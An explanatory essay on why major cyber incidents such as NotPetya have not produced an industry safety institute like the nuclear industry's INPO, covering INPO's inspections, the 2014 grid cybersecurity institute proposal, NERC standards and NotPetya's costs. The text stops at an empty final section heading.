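# Why Major Cyber Incidents Have Not Produced an Industry Safety Institute Like the Nuclear Industry's

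## The nuclear industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island

In 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the electric utilities that ran America's nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade their own plants. INPO still evaluates every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. It is the usual example of an industry safety institute, a body that an industry runs and funds, and that sets standards for its members, inspects them and can penalize them for failing. Cybersecurity has no such institute, despite several major incidents. The NotPetya malware crippled shipping lines and drug makers in 2017. Intruders hid in the software of SolarWinds, a supplier to much of the US government, until late 2020. An attack in 2021 shut Colonial Pipeline, a main fuel pipeline for the US East Coast, for several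 days. Voluntary pledges, government rules and a government review board followed.

Colonial Pipeline was hit by ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. NotPetya also demanded a ransom, but it had no working way to restore the files. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening it. Both NotPetya and the SolarWinds intrusion began as software supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a supplier's product so that customers install the malicious code, usually as a routine update. Colonial is part of what governments call critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, fuel, hospitals and payments whose failure would endanger a country's security, economy or public health. Firms in many of these sectors belong to an information-sharing and analysis centre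 (ISAC), a membership body that collects reports of threats and shares them across its sector. Unlike the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an ISAC does not inspect or grade its members.

### The accident and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the second reactor's core melted. The containment building held. World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that Jim Ellis, INPO's chief executive in 2010, blamed human error and faulty equipment and design, but also the industry's weakness in training, emergency response and learning from its own operating experience.

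President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission wanted strict standards from the government, and it told the industry that it "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". Three decades later, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill returned to that sentence when it looked for ways to make offshore drilling safer. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) is one of the fullest public descriptions of INPO. The standard history, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), sorts the Kemeny recommendations under four themes, all of which became part of INPO's work. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists them as management involvement, normative systems (shared expectations about how people in each job should behave), learning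 from experience, and professionalism.

The utilities had come to a similar view of themselves. INPO's directors later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". They dated the idea of an institute to April and May 1979. By then the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, had assembled eight senior executives to steer the industry's response, according to a National Academies account from the time.

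Sources differ on when INPO began. *Changing Business as Usual* dates the founding to December 1979, two months after the Kemeny Commission reported, while *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, published by the trade publication Reliabilityweb, says the utilities incorporated INPO before the final report came out. One date may mark the legal founding and the other the start of work. If the utilities were building the institute through the summer, the Kemeny Commission endorsed a plan already under way. No law or official order created INPO.

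INPO's founders at first wanted directors from outside the nuclear business, to keep it independent. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, write that the founders gave this up because utilities would not have accepted such a board's judgement. The directors have been utility executives, mostly chief executives, ever since. INPO does stay out of lobbying, and Ellis said that it cannot legally advocate for nuclear power.

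### Inspections, grades and lessons

INPO's work begins with written performance objectives and criteria, which describe how a well-run plant operates, maintains its equipment and trains its people, and which exceed legal requirements. INPO also avoids writing its reports as checklists, because a plant that works from a checklist may stop looking for faults that aren't on it.

INPO sends a team to each site about every two years. In 2010 there were 66 sites, with 104 reactors run by 26 utilities. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a team has about 20 people. A third work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers who join for that one inspection and cannot come from the utility under review. Each inspection takes five or six weeks: two weeks on data that the plant sends ahead, two weeks on site, a week writing up the results,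 and sometimes another week going over them with INPO's president.

On site, the team reviews operations, maintenance and engineering, as well as matters that cut across departments, such as how the plant investigates its own mistakes. It watches crews handle simulated emergencies and, when the schedule allows, observes start-ups and shutdowns. Both the plant and the inspectors learn from this peer evaluation, because the borrowed staff take home better practices they have seen elsewhere. Ellis said some 13,000 people had taken part by 2010.

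INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. Each year, usually in November, INPO's president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room at their annual conference and shows them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1, an honour that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award. Around 2010, some 40 percent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

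One chief executive described the meeting to Rees, in a passage that Taylor and Wolak reprint, as "management by embarrassment". The executives with top grades were proud, and those at the bottom squirmed. In this executive's view, the meeting depended on ego, because people who had risen to the top of a large utility could not bear to look like poor performers in front of their peers.

INPO at first sent each evaluation report to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers into improving. Rees read dozens of these reports and concluded that the inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives feared what might follow from frank written reports. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Ellis said this made discussions more candid. It also means that outsiders cannot read the inspectors' findings.

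Between visits, when a plant has a failure that others could learn from, INPO posts the lesson on a private website without naming the plant. It now also writes up trends across several plants and recommends how stations should respond, its executive vice president Jeff Place said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). INPO also accredits the utilities' training programmes. A panel of five, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, decides every six years whether to renew a programme's accreditation. The NRC relies on these decisions for compliance with its training rule and checks the process once a year. Place called accreditation the only INPO activity directly connected to federal regulation.

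### What happens to a poor performer

A plant with problems first gets help. It has to write down what it will do about each finding, INPO follows up, and other utilities may lend it staff. INPO cannot order a reactor to close, but in its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut a plant or delay a start-up until they had fixed a particular fault.

Plant owners also have a financial reason to seek good grades from INPO. They insure against damage and lost output at their own sites through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by the industry. NEIL's staff may visit INPO's office once a year or more to look at the grades, though they cannot take copies, and NEIL charges plants with top grades lower premiums. NEIL also expects its policyholders to be active members of INPO. A utility that left would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get oversight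 as good as INPO's. No utility has ever tried. In practice, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, NEIL's board would soon be discussing whether to withdraw that utility's cover.

The federal Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also binds the plants together. It limits an operator's liability to the public after an accident, and it makes every reactor owner contribute if the damages exceed the insurance of the plant where the accident happened. In *Why is INPO far more effective*, Devanney, a critic of the NRC, calls this arrangement a suicide pact and thinks the utilities founded INPO when they understood what they had signed. This probably overstates the importance of one motive. But he also points out that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and NEIL's rules support this.

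Besides the insurer, plants face the NRC, which can order them to close. INPO meets with the agency four times a year to discuss trends, and it notifies the agency when it finds serious problems at a particular plant.

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, was a test of this system. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety problems throughout the plant, including employees asleep on the job. They blamed managers who would not enforce standards, a headquarters that did not support changes, and old company habits that stood in the way. A second evaluation a year later again found serious problems. INPO's president then wrote a stern letter to Philadelphia Electric's chief executive and met privately with him and his colleagues, but the next evaluation still found many faults.

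In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the order. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned both the plan and the senior managers who had written it. The company's board then pushed its top executives into early retirement in 1988. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and safety and reliability improved.

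Probably neither INPO nor the NRC would have succeeded alone. INPO had pressed Philadelphia Electric in private for more than two years and failed. Its panel succeeded when the company had a closed plant and needed the government's consent to reopen it. The NRC had the power to close the plant, but it was in a poor position to tell the company's board, as fellow executives could, that its managers were not up to the job. People in the industry tell this as the story of how INPO got its clout. So do Taylor and Wolak, whose version leaves out the NRC's order closing the plant.

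### How much safer INPO made the plants

The industry's performance has improved greatly on nearly every measure since 1979. Ellis told the oil spill commission that a typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. These figures come from INPO's own chief executive, but other research also found improvement. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which estimated that a running plant's chance of an unplanned outage at any given moment fell markedly after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants that had been worst before.

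That last finding is what one would expect if INPO mainly improved the worst-performing plants. Some of it could also be regression to the mean, since plants with a bad early run tend to do better later even without intervention.

The gains are easier to show than to attribute to INPO. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no nonmembers to compare with the members. The NRC tightened its own oversight in the same years, and the utilities' joint research institute was writing standard safety guidelines. Taylor and Wolak list other possible causes: a few large companies bought up many of the plants, regulators began to reward owners for keeping reactors running, and wholesale electricity markets made downtime expensive. The NRC's reforms can explain the drop in outages that researchers had already measured by 1996, but the markets and most of the mergers cannot, because they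 came in the late 1990s or later. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to model INPO's effect directly in a 1998 study and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

Reliability is also only a proxy for the most important risk, another meltdown. The United States has had none since 1979, but that is weak evidence of INPO's effect. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts three significant accidents in some 18,500 reactor-years worldwide, or about one in 6,000. A hundred American reactors running for thirty years make 3,000 reactor-years. At the world average rate, that fleet would have had about a 60 percent chance of no accident even if INPO had made no difference. The clean record is therefore consistent with either a large effect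 or a small one. Rates of unplanned outages and automatic shutdowns, which are minor but more frequent, are better evidence, assuming that plants with fewer of them are also less likely to have a serious accident.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and it has asked whether a body that the industry funds can judge the industry impartially. Because INPO's grades are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the 80 to 90 percent of plants that get one of the top two grades are very good or are graded leniently. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead credits safety improvements to the protest movements of the 1970s, whose members learned enough engineering and law to find each plant's faults, and to the stricter regulation that followed the accident. This account is largely compatible with one that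 credits INPO, because frightened neighbours and a tougher NRC were a large part of what made the utilities willing to submit to one another's oversight.

### Five conditions for the model

Admirers of INPO tend to want a similar body for other industries. The oil spill commission recommended one for offshore drilling, and Hayden, Hébert and Tierney (2014), in *Cybersecurity and the North American Electric Grid*, recommended one for the power grid. Whether the model would work elsewhere depends on what made it work for nuclear power. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, argued that self-regulation can work in some settings and that economists had overlooked this because they studied individual behaviour rather than groups. They examined self-regulation from several angles, including an industry's shared morality, outside pressure, and the role of the state and third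 parties. Together with INPO's history, that article and Rees's book suggest five conditions, though neither sets out a checklist.

Self-regulation of this kind depends on a shared fate, in which one firm's failure threatens the business of every other firm. After the accident, Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", and Rees took his title from the remark. Nuclear utilities are unusually exposed to one another's failures because electricity has other sources, so a frightened public can do without reactors, as Germany decided after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Taylor and Wolak contrast them with the banks, which suffered a backlash after the crash of 2008 but could not be abolished.

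Self-regulation like INPO's is easier when firms are few and similar. A few dozen companies can meet in one room, and an engineer from one plant can judge another only if the two have a good deal in common. The oil spill commission thought differences among firms were the main obstacle to copying INPO exactly for drilling, where companies range from global giants to small explorers and move their rigs between different kinds of geology. But the firms do not have to be very few or very similar. As late as 1991, 101 utilities owned some share of a nuclear plant, and American reactors varied more in design than French ones. The utilities were not close before the accident either, and executives told Rees that each had behaved like an "island unto itself". So some of the cohesion that outsiders see in the nuclear industry is a product of INPO and of the fright that led to it.

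INPO can judge a plant because twenty people can spend two weeks inside it, talking to the crews and watching them work. When INPO was founded, most plant owners sold power at regulated prices in their own territories, so they had little to lose by letting engineers from other utilities look around. Michael Bromwich, who regulated offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, doubted that oil companies would be as open, because an inspector on a rig may see technology that a competitor would like to have.

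The chemical industry shows what happens when self-regulation lacks a sanction that members cannot ignore. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, chemical companies adopted a joint code called Responsible Care. Their fortunes were partly linked, since each accident lowered the share prices of companies in related lines of business. The American trade association can expel members that break the code, but in practice enforcement has rested on leading firms pressing the others at meetings. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, a Tuck School of Business article on Andrew King's research, reports that the programme shielded members' share prices from each other's accidents but did not make the members perform better. The code had no inspections or real penalty, and King worries that regulators trust such codes more than they should. INPO's members, by contrast, face NEIL's premiums, private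 pressure from their peers, and the memory of what happened to Philadelphia Electric's executives.

Industry self-regulation needs a regulator that would otherwise step in. The electric utilities that built INPO also had to deal with coal ash, the toxic residue of their coal-fired plants. Political opposition had blocked federal and state rules, so the utilities offered a voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency stood back. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The plainest difference between the two regimes is that coal ash had no equivalent of the NRC, though they differed in other ways as well, and nobody expected coal ash to end the coal business. *Changing Business as Usual* concludes that industry self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. The threat of intervention also has to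 be credible to the people who run the firms. Peach Bottom's managers could put off INPO's president for years, but they could not put off an order to close.

### INPO in 2026

INPO now has about 300 staff, with some 60 more on loan from the industry, and Place told Gallier that just under 70 percent of its stations need only its lightest level of monitoring. The strain comes from start-ups, several of them with Silicon Valley money, that want to build small reactors of new designs. They lack the utilities' memory of 1979 and have little wish for another inspector. Camacho reported in April that of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that TerraPower,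 which was already in the supplier programme, joined INPO itself in July. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, who worked at INPO on loan before he joined the commission, defends the plan by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

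## The 2014 proposal for an electric grid cybersecurity institute

In February 2014, three former officials proposed that the power companies of the United States and Canada create their own version of INPO to protect the electric grid from cyberattacks. Michael Hayden had directed the CIA and the National Security Agency, Curt Hébert had chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate power system, and Susan Tierney had been an assistant secretary of energy. They wrote for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank that had begun a project on grid security the year before. No cyberattack had yet disrupted the North American grid, and the three urged the industry to act before one did. The industry has not created the institute. By 2014 the grid already had mandatory cybersecurity standards, which grew out of an earlier disaster that was not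 caused by a cyberattack.

### The 2003 blackout and NERC

In August 2003, a tree branch in Ohio set off a blackout that spread across the northeastern United States and into Canada. It lasted more than a day, affected about 50 million people and cost about $6 billion, by the Department of Energy's estimate. A software failure may also have played a large part, according to Hayden and colleagues, but nobody had attacked the system.

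The grid already had a form of self-regulation through the North American Electric Reliability Council, a voluntary industry group formed after another northeastern blackout, in 1965. After 2003, at a daylong conference described in Electricity Forum's *Electric Industry Is Urged to Be More Tightly Linked*, some engineers discussed adding a peer review system like the nuclear industry's, in which experts from different control rooms would audit one another's workplaces.

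Congress instead gave the industry's rules the force of law. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 told FERC to certify an organization that would write and enforce reliability standards for the bulk power system, which consists mainly of high-voltage transmission lines and large generators. In 2006 FERC certified the old council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. Lisa Murkowski, the chair of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, said at an April 2017 hearing that Congress had decided against letting FERC write the standards itself and had chosen a process that involved the industry, because the requirements were so complex and technical (*Efforts to Protect U.S. Energy Delivery Systems from Cybersecurity Threats*, 2018).

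NERC is therefore partly a private body and partly an arm of the government. NERC (2016) described itself as an "independent, self-regulatory, not-for-profit corporation". A committee of its members elects its trustees, but the trustees must be independent of the companies they oversee. An amendment in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting Agenda* (2008) would have given a new trustee 10 days to leave a conflicting job and 60 days to deal with a conflicting investment. Unlike INPO's founders, NERC could insist on outside trustees, because the law requires companies to follow its standards whatever they think of its board.

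FERC can also send NERC's work back. Each requirement carries a "violation risk factor", a rating of how much harm a breach could do, and in 2008 NERC's board revised 12 of these ratings on FERC's orders. The trustees wanted the minutes to record members' concerns about how such orders interfered with the process for writing standards.

### How the cybersecurity standards work

FERC approved NERC's first cybersecurity standards in 2008, and some companies had to begin complying that July. The standards required companies to identify their critical computer systems, set up security management, train the people with access, protect networks, buildings and individual machines, report incidents, and plan how to respond and recover. They applied only to the bulk power system. Local distribution utilities, which carry power from the high-voltage lines to homes and businesses, are outside FERC's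 jurisdiction.

NERC works through regional bodies, which audit companies against a standard worksheet for each rule. One of these bodies, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), listed its ways of handling a violation in a conference presentation (NPCC, 2022). "Compliance exceptions" and a procedure called "find, fix, track" are meant for violations that pose little risk. More serious cases go into a notice of penalty, which may be a line in a spreadsheet or a full document. The company has to correct the fault in every case.

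Hayden and colleagues credited this system with much of the industry's progress and did not want to abolish it, but they thought it gave companies little reason to do more than the minimum. Writing a standard takes so long that attackers can change their methods in the meantime. Enforcement could also penalize diligence, because a company with strict internal controls checks itself more often and thoroughly, and so finds more breaches of the standards. In 2014 NERC and FERC put most potential violations through an enforcement process, so a careful company could face more penalties than a careless one that had not looked. FERC said in November 2013 that it favoured concentrating enforcement on the larger risks, and lighter treatment of small lapses should weaken this perverse incentive.

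Utilities also hesitated to report problems to the electricity sector's information-sharing centre because it was part of NERC, which might fine them for what they disclosed. NERC had set up a firewall between information sharing and enforcement, but Hayden and colleagues wanted a full separation, perhaps with the centre as a subsidiary in its own premises. NERC was still running the centre in 2016.

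Other critics think the standards are too weak. Mabee (2020), a private campaigner for grid security, complained to FERC about the physical security standard, a companion to the cybersecurity rules. It lets another utility review a company's risk assessment and security plan, and no regulator has to decide whether the plan would work. Mabee counted four citations under the physical security rules in the six years after an attack on a California substation, all for administrative violations. So few citations could mean that companies complied or that nobody looked hard. Either way, this peer review lacks the consequences that INPO's members face.

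### The North American Transmission Forum

The engineers' idea of peer review survived in a voluntary group, the North American Transmission Forum. Its president, Tom Galloway, writes in T&D World's *Tackling Today's Reliability Challenges* that the 2003 blackout also led 16 companies to found what became the Forum. He says the mandatory standards are meant to prevent cascading outages and large losses of power, while the Forum's members want to do better than that and exchange information frankly to do so.

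The Forum's peer reviews did copy INPO's. NERC's minutes for May 2008 record that the Forum was about to begin its first performance review "using the INPO structure", with site visits. The reviewers were to look at operator training, operating tools and vegetation management (keeping trees away from power lines). These were obvious topics after the 2003 blackout, and they did not include security. T&D World's *Grid* describes later reviews as weeklong visits by about 20 people from the industry, the same size as INPO's teams. It reports that the Forum has 74 members, with about 80 percent of the high-voltage circuit miles in the United States and Canada.

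It is less clear whether the reviews now cover cybersecurity. Galloway writes that the Forum has put more emphasis on cyber and physical security, but he describes members quickly sharing information about threats and defences, not inspections. Platte River Power Authority, a member, writes in *North American Transmission Forum (NATF) Peer Review* that the teams examine "selected practice areas" and topics that cut across departments, which could include security. In Galloway's account, the Forum also relies on members' candour and commitment, and he mentions no grades or penalties.

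The Forum also had some trouble with outsiders. In 2008 it was negotiating over its confidentiality with TAPS, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines. NERC had its own programme for evaluating how ready companies were to run the grid reliably. By May 2008 the industry was questioning whether that programme was still worth having, and NERC's chairman asked a committee to recommend what to do with it. Companies that now had to pass mandatory audits may have seen less point in a second kind of inspection. If so, a third would probably have been hard to introduce.

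### What the institute would have done

Hayden and colleagues proposed an Institute for Electric Grid Cybersecurity with five functions. It would write performance criteria and evaluate individual facilities against them. It would also study systemic risks, analyse cyber incidents and share the lessons, give technical help to companies that struggled to meet the criteria, and help train and accredit security staff.

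INPO already did four of these for nuclear plants. The study of systemic risks was new, and the proposal included it because a failure on the grid can spread. Losing one substation might black out a region or cut off a pipeline or a water system, and the substation's owner might be a small utility with little money for security. No single company can see where such critical points are. The institute would have compiled a national inventory of them so that the industry knew where to spend first.

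Members would pay for the institute through dues, as INPO's members do. INPO then had about 400 staff and a budget of nearly $100 million a year. The proposal also called for the Department of Energy to fund the research on systemic risks, and suggested that the institute use federal seed money to start a fund for owners of critical equipment who could not afford to protect it.

Sternstein, in *Industry Needs To Do More To Protect the Power Grid*, a press report on the release, noted that joining would be optional and that NERC and FERC would keep their existing roles. The proposal therefore depended on incentives, and it included several, one of which was protection from lawsuits. A utility that cut off customers in response to a warning might be liable for the harm, as might one that ignored the warning and then suffered an outage. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress had limited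 the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism products, and Hayden and colleagues wanted similar protection for any utility that got a favourable evaluation from the institute. This was probably less useful than it sounds, because regulated utilities mostly had protection already. The terms on which they sell power generally shield them from claims over outages caused by ordinary negligence. Hayden and colleagues also doubted that Congress would pass such a law soon, and told the industry not to wait for it.

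Insurance was the second incentive, as it is for INPO's members. In 2014 an electric utility could hardly buy insurance for its own losses from a cyberattack. Insurers had little data on how often attacks happened or what they cost, and they feared a "cyber hurricane", a wave of large claims before they had built up reserves. Many companies also wrongly thought their existing policies covered them. Hayden and colleagues proposed that the federal government reinsure cyber losses above a set amount, as it had done for terrorism since 2002, and withdraw as the private market grew.

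The two plans depended on each other. Insurers could have used the institute's evaluations to price their policies, but only after many utilities had joined, and better insurance was supposed to be a reason to join. The nuclear industry did not face this problem because its plants had to carry insurance anyway and nearly all of it came from one company. The federal backstop could have solved the problem, but it also required an act of Congress.

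Some smaller inducements needed less from Congress. Where a programme required utilities to adopt the federal government's new voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, agencies could accept a satisfactory evaluation as proof that they had. State regulators, many of whom knew little about computer security, could use the institute's judgement when deciding whether a utility might charge customers for its security spending. This may have been the most practical benefit for utilities that could pass on their costs, but it would not have helped power generators that sell in competitive markets, because they have no captive customers to charge.

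### About 3,200 utilities

The proposal itself identified the main difficulty, which was the number and variety of potential members. INPO's members were a small group running similar plants. The United States had roughly 3,200 distribution utilities, and the institute was also meant to include generators, transmission companies and grid operators across the continent. About 2,000 of the distribution utilities were publicly owned, many of them by cities, and others were rural cooperatives. Investor-owned companies were a minority but sold about 63 percent of the electricity. State commissions regulated the investor-owned companies, while cities and cooperatives mostly governed themselves.

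Hayden and colleagues feared that so many members would struggle to agree on best practices, that the institute would have little power to change their behavior, and that sensitive information would be hard to keep secure among them. They asked for careful thought about governance but did not propose a design.

The institute's workload would also have been much larger than INPO's. If it had visited each distribution utility every two years, as INPO visits nuclear plants, it would have had to carry out about 1,600 evaluations a year. INPO had carried out only slightly more than that in its entire history. The institute could have visited small utilities less often or sent smaller teams, and the proposal did recommend criteria that reflected how much each company contributed to the overall risk. But lighter inspections every ten years would have made it a different kind of institution from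 INPO.

An institute of only the largest companies would have been easier to build, and the Transmission Forum shows that a few dozen members can cover most of the high-voltage network. But such an institute would have left out the companies of greatest concern in the 2014 proposal. NERC's standards already covered the bulk power system, so the gap was in distribution, where attackers might strike several local utilities at once or find a small company that owned a vital substation. Small utilities also had the weakest reasons to join, because much of the benefit of their security spending would have gone to their neighbours.

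### What became of the proposal

According to the report, the Center's staff and the three authors would take its recommendations to policymakers in the coming months. The project's page, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electric Grid Cybersecurity Initiative*, lists the launch event on 28 February 2014 and nothing after it. The page does not explain why the industry never took up the idea, so any explanation is an inference from the proposal and its circumstances.

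The government took a different approach in 2015, when Congress made the Department of Energy the lead agency for the energy sector's cybersecurity and allowed the energy secretary to issue emergency orders if the president declared a grid emergency. At the Senate hearing two years later, the department's Patricia Hoffman described its work with industry. Her examples, neither of which involved an outside inspector, were a voluntary programme for sharing threat data and a tool companies could use to assess their own security.

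One likely reason is that the grid had not had the kind of disaster that drives an industry to create a safety institute. The 2003 blackout had already produced NERC. Cyberattacks cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and Mabee cited them as a warning, but they did not hit American utilities.

The proposal also lacked a threat that would push distribution utilities to join. Hayden and colleagues argued that the institute would relieve pressure on Congress and FERC to regulate more heavily, but distribution utilities faced little such pressure. A bill to extend FERC's cybersecurity powers beyond the bulk power system had passed the House in 2010, and another had cleared a Senate committee in 2011, but neither became law. Hayden and colleagues also opposed extending FERC's powers to distribution, because local systems differ so much and because they thought mandatory standards encouraged a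 narrow focus on compliance. They may have been right about that, but it meant that a utility that declined to join could expect nothing worse than the status quo.

The utilities also did not share a fate as nuclear plants do. The grid is more tightly connected than the nuclear fleet, since one company's fault can black out another's customers, as in 2003. But the public cannot give up electricity. The 2003 blackout cost about $120 for each of the 50 million people affected, and most of the utilities' customers had no other supplier. The blackout led to a law, but it did not make anyone in the industry fear that the industry would end.

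## How companies and governments responded to NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, three years after the grid proposal, NotPetya began scrambling data on computers in Ukraine, and within hours it had disabled companies far outside the country. The attackers had broken into the firm behind M.E.Doc, accounting software that Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes, and hidden a backdoor in its updates. The malware reached multinationals through their Ukrainian offices. The American drug maker Merck had a server in Ukraine that checked for M.E.Doc updates automatically. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000.

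NotPetya spread fast because it combined two tools. EternalBlue, which the National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group leaked in April 2017, exploited a flaw in Windows. Mimikatz collected passwords from a computer's memory. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, but a single unpatched machine could give NotPetya the passwords it needed to enter patched ones.

### The losses

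For *Pirates without Borders*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) searched company filings and about 4,500 news articles for firms that had reported damage from NotPetya. They found usable data for eight listed companies.

| Company | Reported cost | Share of the company's assets | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | 0.7% | Manufacturing, research and sales stopped; vaccine orders went unfilled |
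| FedEx | $400 million | 1.2% | Its European subsidiary, TNT Express, was still working by hand six weeks later |
| Maersk | $300 million | 0.4% | The shipping line reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| Mondelez | $180 million | 0.3% | The food company's logistics broke down |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | 0.5% | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
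| Nuance | $92 million | 1.6% | Hospitals lost its dictation and transcription service |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | 0.6% | Some sites had no email for days |
| WPP | $15 million | under 0.1% | Separate systems within the advertising group limited the damage |

These are the companies' own figures, and they mix lost sales with repair costs. Merck's $670 million covers only 2017, while its insurance claim came to $1.4 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Even the larger sum would have been about 1.4 percent of Merck's assets. Maersk ran nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to Columbia SIPA (2022), but its volumes fell by only 20 percent because staff handled the rest manually. The eight companies' share prices fell by about 5 percent on average after they disclosed the damage, but none came close to failing.

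The total damage is much less certain. The White House said in February 2018 that NotPetya had caused "billions of dollars in damage" but gave no exact figure. The usual estimate of more than $10 billion comes from Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, who gave it to the journalist Andy Greenberg in 2018 as a White House assessment. The government has not published the calculation.

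The eight companies' losses add up to $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of that. Crosignani and colleagues left out Ukrainian and Russian firms, private companies, hospitals and government agencies, whose losses may well account for the gap. According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), the security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If that share applied to financial losses, the total would be at least $9 billion. But an antivirus company can count infected machines far more easily than costs, and a ruined network in Kyiv probably cost less than one at Merck.

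### The cost to customers

Crosignani and colleagues also studied companies that NotPetya never infected but that depended on a company it did infect. Using a database of trading relationships, they identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight infected firms. They compared how profits changed after the attack at these companies and at similar ones with no such link, matched by industry, country and size. They give the example of two American makers of medical equipment, one of which ships with Maersk and the other with a competitor that NotPetya did not infect. The full sample had 15,781 firms and covered 2014 to 2018.

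Yearly earnings as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points among the hit firms' customers, relative to the comparison group. The median firm earned about 5 percent of its assets, so its earnings fell by roughly a quarter. The drop was 2.9 points for customers with fewer than five suppliers in the affected industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Neither the hit firms' own suppliers nor the customers' customers had a significant loss. The two groups' profits had moved together before 2017, which supports the comparison.

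Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight firms lost directly, and repeat the ratio in the abstract of their 2023 *Journal of Financial Economics* article. The dollar figure is less reliable than the regression result behind it. A fall of 1.3 percentage points, applied to the customers' assets as the study reports them, would come to more than $100 billion a year. The $7.3 billion is instead almost exactly 1.3 percent of the customers' yearly earnings, so the conversion seems to have treated a drop of 1.3 percentage points as a drop of 1.3 percent. The larger sum isn't credible either, because the regression weights all customers equally, while the largest hold most of the assets. Customers probably did lose more than the firms that NotPetya hit, but how many times more is uncertain.

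The harm was not trivial for each victim, but it was spread over so many that no group of them forced a change. Customers covered it by spending cash and drawing on bank credit lines, for which the banks charged them somewhat more, and they did not cut jobs or investment. They could also switch suppliers without acting collectively. Within six months they had taken on 13 to 15 percent more new suppliers in the affected industries than comparable firms had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them. Some business therefore went to other firms in the same industries. A shipping line or food company could gain from a competitor's disruption, whereas a nuclear utility in 1979 had every reason to fear an accident at another utility.

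### Attribution and punishment

Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the White House followed within hours. Tariq Ahmad, a Foreign Office minister, said that "specifically the Russian military" was responsible, DW reported. The White House called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilize Ukraine and promised "international consequences". Russia denied involvement.

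Governments responded with sanctions and criminal charges. In March 2018 the US Treasury cited NotPetya when it imposed sanctions on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and several of its officers. The European Union sanctioned the GRU unit involved in July 2020. That October, the US Department of Justice charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks, and estimated that just three American victims had lost nearly $1 billion. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a trial is unlikely.

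It is hard to know whether any of this deterred Russia. Crosignani and colleagues wanted credible deterrence so that state hackers would at least try to keep an attack from spreading beyond its target. NotPetya spread to 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft, so its makers already had some reason to want better control of it.

### The dispute over war exclusions

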